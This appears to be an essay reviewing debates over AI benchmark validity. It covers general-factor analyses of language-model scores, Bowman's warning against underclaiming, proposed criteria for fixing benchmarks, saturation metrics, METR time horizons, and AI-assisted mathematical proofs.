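The first principal component explains 8% of the variance in scores on 12 unrelated tests, and 50% if the tests correlate at 0.45, which is typical of human mental tests. *Factor analysis* is a similar method that first sets aside the variation peculiar to each test, then looks for a few dimensions, called factors, that explain what the tests share. When one factor dominates, researchers call it a *general factor*.

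Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, began with 3,862 models from a public repository and removed near-copies, which left 591. Scores on 12 tests of common sense, mathematics, reading and subject knowledge had an average correlation of 0.73, well above the human figure, and they found a strong general factor. They call this factor "artificial general ability" because they think the models may be showing achievement, the product of training on similar material, more than intelligence, the ability to handle novel problems.

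Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, repeated the exercise with newer models and harder tests. The data came from a leaderboard on which one company runs every model itself. On it, 96 model configurations (each a model at one setting, such as high or low reasoning effort) had scores on all 12 benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks imitate paid professional work or tasks with many steps. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, and the first component accounted for 79.4% of the variance. The professional benchmarks did not form a separate factor under the rule Zhu had set in advance.

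These correlations are the best answer to the objection that nobody has a list of the tasks that make up "language understanding" or knows how much each should count. If one model beats another on every task, it ranks higher under any set of weights. Correlations of 0.7 or 0.8 are weaker than that, but they mean that most reasonable weightings will produce similar rankings. A benchmark's creators could then choose tasks for convenience and still rank models about as well as a careful designer would. This defence works only for tasks that follow the common pattern, and only for comparisons between models.

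### What the general factor measures

The general factor summarizes correlations that could have several causes. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) includes among them a mechanism that the models share, overlapping training data, and later models being better at everything. Human test-takers are a sample from a population, whereas developers build each new model to beat the last one, often on known tests.

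The models' age and size explain part of the pattern. Release date explained about half of the variation in Zhu's main factor (*R*² = 0.505). Adjusting for date cut the factor's share of the common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%, although with so few models the true reduction could be anywhere from zero to more than 30 points. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed 19 language and reasoning exercises and found a factor that accounted for 72% of the common variance and partly tracked the number of parameters, the adjustable values in a model (*R*² = 0.474). After Kearns controlled for size, the average correlation between exercises fell from 0.64 to 0.48, which still leaves the models about as consistent across tests as people are.

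A link with release date doesn't show that the factor is spurious either. If models were improving in general, newer ones would be better at most things, which would produce this pattern. But targeted training would produce the same pattern. If a school coached its pupils a little harder each year for the same twelve exams, marks would rise in all twelve, and an analyst who pooled the year groups would find a strong general factor. The analyst couldn't tell from the correlations alone whether the pupils had become better at anything outside the exams.

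The number of factors is also less settled than one might infer from a figure like 79.4%. Zhu notes that Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) found three factors in a study of 29 models and 27 tasks. In Kearns's data, the single dominant factor was replaced by two of similar size once the analysis allowed for scores flattening out near the top and bottom of the scale, even without adjusting for model size. Krakauer found that the first component's share of the variance in four benchmarks fell from 92% to 64% when models trained to reason at length arrived in late 2024, but the two groups contained only eight and four models.

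Zhu also predicted each model's score on one benchmark from its scores on the other eleven, a test closer to what defenders of general benchmarks need. For the four professional benchmarks, a plain average of the other scores explained 77% of the variance, and three factors explained 81%. Three factors predicted better than the average with linear methods but worse with methods based on decision trees, which were less accurate overall. So a single index captures most of the differences between these models, but probably misses something.

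Even a very strong factor describes only what the chosen tests have in common. It can't reflect a skill that none of them requires. It also can't reflect a skill that all the models lack, because a test that every model fails produces no differences to correlate. A leaderboard could therefore have one dominant factor even if every model on it had the same large gap in ability.

### The risk of understating ability

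In *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, Samuel Bowman (2021), one of GLUE's creators, accepts that hype is a serious problem. But he argues that researchers had started to overcorrect by describing language systems as less capable than they were, the opposite of the error that Raji and colleagues criticize.

Much of this criticism relied on old results. In 2017 Robin Jia and Percy Liang showed that adding a sentence to a passage could mislead reading-comprehension systems but not people. The best system they tested scored 81 on the normal questions and 39 on one set of altered ones. By 2019 a newer model scored 69 on that set, yet researchers still cited the 2017 result as a weakness of "current" systems. Bowman also sampled ten conference papers from 2021 that analysed language models. None examined a model released after summer 2019, and half looked only at BERT, a 2018 model. On one test of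 common sense, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while DeBERTa, the Microsoft model that passed the human score on SuperGLUE, got 96%.

Another example is Emily Bender and Alexander Koller's argument that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning. Bowman finds this convincing if "meaning" is the relation between words and the world outside language. But he points out that the argument does not predict how well such a system will translate or answer questions, although other researchers cited it as though it did.

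Bowman's last example concerns adversarial testing, which Raji and colleagues recommend. Some test sets contain only items that a particular model got wrong, so that model scores zero by design. One could build such a set for a careful human, too, from questions on which that person happened to disagree with the majority. These tests show that failures exist but not how common they are in ordinary use. Bowman asks anyone who reports a failure to state what kind of model failed, whether it was well behind the best available, and whether the test was built to trick it.

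Bowman gives two reasons why the error is dangerous. First, a company that can see its system working well has little reason to trust researchers who say it understands nothing, and may then ignore them when they correctly warn that it is biased. Second, in the longer term, governments and researchers are unlikely to prepare in time for abilities that experts keep playing down. Bowman expected language technology to disrupt medicine, law and education and to make surveillance and misinformation more effective. He also took seriously the possibility that highly capable systems with badly specified goals could cause a catastrophe.

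None of this refutes the 2021 paper, which leaves open how capable any system is. Bowman cites it in agreement that better benchmarks alone are unlikely to be enough. But a reader who doubts a score can easily come to doubt the system too, and the paper's preferred methods do little to prevent this. A researcher who relied only on those fault-finding methods could compile a long list of weaknesses and be slow to notice that new systems were improving broadly.

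### What evidence would settle the matter?

The two sides disagree most about whether a benchmark score predicts performance on tasks outside the test set. *Benchmarks as Microscopes* (Saxon, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) argues that general benchmarks predict it badly and that specialists should build tests for particular uses. It cites Air Canada, which was held liable after its chatbot promised a customer a discount that did not exist. The chatbot presumably ran on a model with excellent general scores. But one failure is weak evidence that scores predict badly, because a model with lower scores might have made more such promises. Testing the claim would require giving many models the same customer-service work and checking whether those with higher scores broke the airline's rules less often.

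A convincing study would take its outside tasks from people who need the work done and had no part in the benchmark, as Fang and colleagues did with images. The researchers would record their predictions before seeing the results. They would also compare models of similar age and size, so that general improvement from year to year could not by itself produce a correlation between benchmark scores and performance on the outside tasks. Scores used to guide research need to rank the models roughly correctly on the new tasks, but certifying a system requires a given score to correspond to a known failure rate, which is much harder to show.

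For language models, Zhu's prediction exercise is a partial version of such a study. Release date and a measure of scale explained 46% of the variance in the professional benchmarks, while the average of the other scores explained 77%, so the scores held a good deal of information that release date and scale did not. But all the data came from one leaderboard. When Zhu predicted one professional benchmark, the other three were among the predictors, and Zhu did not try leaving out all four. Zhu also leaves open whether the scores predict performance on realistic professional work assessed by someone else. The tests' haphazard origins would matter much less if the scores predicted that performance among models of the same age and size. But if release date predicted it just as well, buyers would learn little more from the scores than which model was newest.

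## Attempts to repair benchmarks, and what saturation shows

Some researchers accept most of the criticism of existing benchmarks but think better ones could measure what they are meant to. In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) call benchmarking in their field "broken" and set out four criteria for a repaired benchmark.

### Four criteria

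The first is validity. If one system clearly beats another on the benchmark, it should also do better on any other reasonable test of the same task in the same kind of text. The test data must therefore cover the words and constructions people use in that kind of text, and must not contain quirks that let a system score well without being able to do the task.

Second, the labels should be right, and the benchmark should allow for questions on which sensible people disagree. Bowman and Dahl ask whether "Ed ate a burrito" entails "Ed ate a sandwich". Most Americans would say no, but some pedants and regulators have argued that it does. A person answers with their own opinion, while a model trained on thousands of labelled examples can learn which answer annotators usually give, and so outscore any single human without understanding the sentences better.

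The third criterion is having enough test items to detect a real difference between two systems. The number needed is roughly proportional to *d*/Δ², where Δ is the difference in accuracy and *d* is the share of items that only one of the two systems gets right. Improving from 98% to 98.1% removes a twentieth of the errors, as does improving from 80% to 81%, but Bowman and Dahl estimate that detecting the first takes about a hundred times as much data. That holds if *d* stays the same; if *d* fell in proportion to the error rate, the increase would be closer to tenfold. A test with 500,000 examples and ten annotations for each would cost more than $1 million.

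Finally, a benchmark should not favour a system with harmful social biases over an equally good one without them. Bowman and Dahl doubt that anyone can list all such biases, so they suggest adding separate bias tests to the main one. SuperGLUE already required entrants to take a gender-bias test, but most papers reporting SuperGLUE scores left out the result.

They reject the popular alternative used by Dynabench, a testing platform that keeps its test hard by asking people to write questions that fool a reference model. A rival model can then rank first by making different mistakes from the reference model, even if it makes no fewer, because the test leaves out the questions that only the rival would get wrong.

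Raji and colleagues refuse to repair general benchmarks. The answer to the museum's problems, they write, is "not to add more rooms". In practice their position is closer to Bowman and Dahl's than this suggests, since both groups want well-defined tasks in a stated kind of text. They differ more over who should write the questions. Raji and colleagues want a systematic selection that draws on a theory of the ability being tested. Bowman and Dahl think that experts would write too many questions about whatever linguists already study, and they doubt that a good enough theory exists for most tasks. Raji and colleagues could use that doubt as an argument for dropping broad names like "language understanding". Bowman and Dahl reply, in effect, that researchers can only test models on concrete data and have to make it match the task as well as they can.

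### A survey of 445 benchmarks

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, checked how far later benchmarks for language models met standards like these. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences and narrowed them down with keywords and a language model. 29 experts reviewed the 445 benchmarks that remained. The survey builds on Raji and colleagues' definition of a benchmark.

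| Practice | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Contested definition of what the benchmark measures, or none | about 59% |
| Some evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| At least some items drawn at random from a defined set | 17.1% |
| Uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

The first figure combines the 21.8% of papers that gave no definition with the 47.8% of the rest whose definition was open to dispute. The second is a generous count because it includes papers that only argued that their design captured what users want. The reviewers also had to make judgement calls. When two of them coded the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

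One of the survey's examples is the AIME, a mathematics exam that bans calculators. Its setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a benchmark that reuses its questions gives little evidence of how well a model handles awkward numbers. Bean, Hafner and colleagues, who led the survey, are optimistic in *When high scores don't mean high intelligence* that researchers can fix such faults. Most of their eight recommendations are ordinary good practice, such as defining the thing measured, using statistics and studying the errors. These would improve many benchmarks, but they would not solve the harder problem the critics raised, which is that "reasoning" has no agreed list of tasks to sample from.

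### The paper's later influence

The critique has also reached people who advise regulators. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, by Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, reviews about 110 critical papers for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. The researchers have a practical interest in benchmarks because the EU's AI Act relies on them to help decide which general-purpose models pose a systemic risk. They started from Raji and colleagues' paper, followed its references and citations, and adapted its definition of a benchmark. That method naturally makes the paper central to the review, but the amount of criticism is still notable, with more than half of the 110 papers dating from 2023 or later.

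*The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) extends the critique from measurement to power. High scores bring prestige, citations and public trust, and as the cost of competing rises, these go mostly to rich companies. Branford and Kraft argue that this harms smaller laboratories, marginalised researchers and some groups of users. They classify the harms using four of the political philosopher Iris Marion Young's "faces of oppression": exploitation, marginalisation, powerlessness and cultural imperialism. These harms can occur without cheating, but Branford and Kraft also describe questionable conduct. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a benchmark of hard mathematics problems, and neither OpenAI nor the benchmark's creator, Epoch AI, disclosed the funding until OpenAI announced a model that did well on it.

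Most of this criticism is separate from whether benchmarks are valid, since a valid test could concentrate power just as effectively if it were expensive enough. On validity, Branford and Kraft go too far when they conclude from the survey of 445 benchmarks that many are "largely useless". The survey found that creators often fail to justify their tests, which doesn't show that the tests don't work.

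Bender and Denton both gave talks on the paper in spring 2022. Martin (2022) reports in *AI off the Rails* that Bender called for slower research and for benchmarks specific to a dataset and task. Two years later, in The Markup's *Everyone Is Judging AI by These Tests*, Bender applied the paper's argument to professional exams. If a company advertises its model's score on the US medical licensing exam, people may treat the score as a credential and ask the model for medical advice. Bender also said that such models do not know how to reason, but the weakness of the tests cannot establish that.

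### Passing the human baseline

While researchers argued about how to fix benchmarks, models were overtaking people on the existing ones. In *Human vs. Muppet* (2019), Nikita Nangia and Samuel Bowman estimated the human score on GLUE at 87.1, when BERT scored 80.5. By early July 2019, little more than a year after GLUE's release, the top model scored 88.4.

When SuperGLUE launched in May 2019, the best baseline was nearly 20 points below the human estimate of 89.8. About 20 months later, on 5 January 2021, Google's T5 + Meena passed that estimate with a score of 90.2, according to Endicott in *Microsoft's neural language AI model surpasses human performance in SuperGLUE test*. Microsoft's DeBERTa took the lead the next day with 90.3, a score achieved by combining several models. *DeBERTa*, the paper on the system, gives 89.9 for a single model, and Microsoft advertised that score as a milestone.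 *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) pointed out that a higher average did not mean a win on every task.

The human scores are also less reliable than they look. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) found in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* that people had answered only 100 items on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, while systems answered all 3,245. Workers on a news-reading task earned about $3.60 an hour, which is unlikely to have motivated them to do their best. Some official answers were wrong. For example, the answer key has "true" for a question about whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel, even though shower gel is a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo according to the passage.

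GLUE's hand-written diagnostic sentences offer better evidence of what the leading systems could do. Wang and colleagues reported that when systems passed the human average on GLUE in 2019, their answers on this set had a correlation of only 0.42 with the right answers, against 0.80 for people. GLUE scores had little room left to rise, though systems still struggled with some of the logic the benchmark was supposed to cover. By 2023, Google's PaLM had scored 0.73 on SuperGLUE's version of the set, against 0.77 for people. The two versions use different labels, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but most of the gap had evidently closed.

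Declerck and colleagues also give results for ChatGPT, which answered without first training on SuperGLUE's examples. It scored 58% on a task where guessing would score 50% and the top five systems all scored above 97%. Yet ChatGPT could handle a far wider range of requests than a system tuned to SuperGLUE's eight tasks. In early 2023, then, leaderboard rank depended heavily on training for the benchmark.

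### Measuring saturation

Researchers call a benchmark saturated when it no longer reliably separates the best models and their scores are near its ceiling. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, turned this into a number and applied it to 60 text benchmarks. Their index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best scores, *s*<sub>1</sub> and *s*<sub>5</sub>, with the random error to be expected from a finite test:

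SE = √[(*s*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *s*<sub>1</sub>) + *s*<sub>5</sub>(1 − *s*<sub>5</sub>)) / *m*]

*R* = (*s*<sub>1</sub> − *s*<sub>5</sub>) / SE

index = exp(−*R*²)

The index approaches 1 when the gap is small compared with the error. Akhtar and colleagues call 0.7 or more "high" and 0.9 or more "very high". They set the effective size of the test, *m*, to the square root of the number of items because benchmarks with hundreds of thousands of items would otherwise dominate the comparison.

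Suppose a benchmark has 10,000 items, the best model scores 0.92 and the fifth scores 0.90. The verdict depends almost entirely on *m*.

| How the items count | *m* | SE | *R* | Index | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size ignored | 1 | 0.404 | 0.05 | 0.998 | very high |
| Square root (the default) | 100 | 0.040 | 0.494 | 0.78 | high |
| Every item | 10,000 | 0.004 | 4.94 | practically 0 | very low |

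Under ordinary sampling theory, every item counts, and the two models are easy to tell apart. When every item counts, only 18.3% of the 60 benchmarks stay in their original saturation band, but their order from most to least saturated changes little (a correlation of 0.92). The ranking is therefore more trustworthy than the main result, that 29 of the 60 are highly or very highly saturated, which depends on a modelling choice.

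The formula also ignores how close the scores are to the maximum. If the top five models scored between 0.40 and 0.42 on the same 10,000 items, the index would be 0.92, or "very high", even though every model got most of the questions wrong. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge this and call such cases stagnation, which a new kind of model might end.

They found no sign that keeping test data private prevents saturation. Only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, which is too few to show much, but GLUE's history also suggests that privacy doesn't prevent it, since systems passed the human score even though the test labels were hidden. The effect of age is also uncertain. The saturated share was 42.9% among benchmarks up to two years old and 54.5% among those over five. This trend was not statistically significant on its own, but age and test size were the two most consistent predictors in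 a larger model. Larger tests were less saturated, partly because the formula for the saturation index gives a smaller error, and so a lower index, when a test has more items.

### Mastered, exhausted or never valid

Suppose every candidate now gets full marks on the written driving exam. They may all have mastered the rules of the road. Or the exam may have become too easy to separate good candidates from excellent ones, or coaching schools may have learned which questions tend to come up. It is also possible that the exam was never a valid test of driving.

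Benchmarks can be read in the same three ways, and more than one reading can be true of the same test. Akhtar and colleagues regard saturation as neutral. It is good news on a valid test of a clearly defined ability, but elsewhere it may hide weaknesses. The index cannot separate these cases because it uses only two scores and the number of items. Knowing every model's exact score would not help much, since all three readings predict a cluster of high scores.

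A saturated test may have been mastered, exhausted or never valid, and telling which takes evidence from outside the test. If models have mastered the task, they should do equally well on fresh questions of the same kind, from other sources and with correct labels. If the test is exhausted, harder questions of the same kind should separate the models again. If it was never valid, scores should have predicted little about the broader ability even before they neared the maximum. On this evidence, GLUE was exhausted in 2019, since its diagnostic set still showed a wide gap between systems and people. Whether it was ever valid depends on the ability in question. It was a reasonable guide to which systems handled short English sentences well, but that ability is much narrower than the "general language understanding" in its name.

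### Time horizons

One response to exhausted tests is to measure models in a unit that outlasts any particular set of questions. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, records how long skilled people take over a task and then fits a curve to each model's successes and failures:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>*β*</sup>)

Here *t* is the time a person needs for a task, *β* is how sharply the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the model's *time horizon*, the length of task it completes half the time. In March 2025 the best public models had a horizon of about 50 minutes. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report horizons of up to 27 hours in November 2026, doubling about every 3.6 months.

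METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) also described an expanded set of tasks as nearly saturated, and the November update added much longer ones. But an hour of skilled work means roughly the same thing on the new tasks as on the old ones, whereas a score of 90 on SuperGLUE is not comparable to a 90 on GLUE. The trend therefore continues when the tasks change, so it is hard to explain as practice for one fixed test.

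The trend, however, was measured mostly on software tasks with answers that a computer can check. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that these tasks are "cleaner" than most paid work and that models do worse on messier ones. The November update also tested models on some tasks that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues, however, find improvement on tasks that are hard to score. The results show rapid and fairly broad progress in technical work, but a horizon of 27 hours does not mean that a model can do any job that takes a person 27 hours.

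### Proofs of open problems

Some evidence from mathematics does not depend on a question set. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof (The Decoder, May 2026). In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found the proof with Anthropic's model Claude. It is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean community certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

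Several common objections to benchmarks do not apply to these results. No model could have memorised the answers, because nobody had them. There was no answer key that could contain mistakes, and nobody chose the problems because they were easy to mark. There is also no gap between the test and the ability it stands for, because mathematicians wanted the proofs themselves. A single proof is enough to refute the claim that AI can only repeat its training data.

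The proofs are weaker evidence of general ability. Alpöge guided the approach for much of the work, so the Riemann proof does not show what Claude would have done alone. A list of solved problems also gives no success rate, even within mathematics. And mathematics suits current training methods unusually well. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* notes that answers in mathematics and programming are easy to verify, so both are natural targets for reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct results. It cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check, such as deciding which research question is worth asking.
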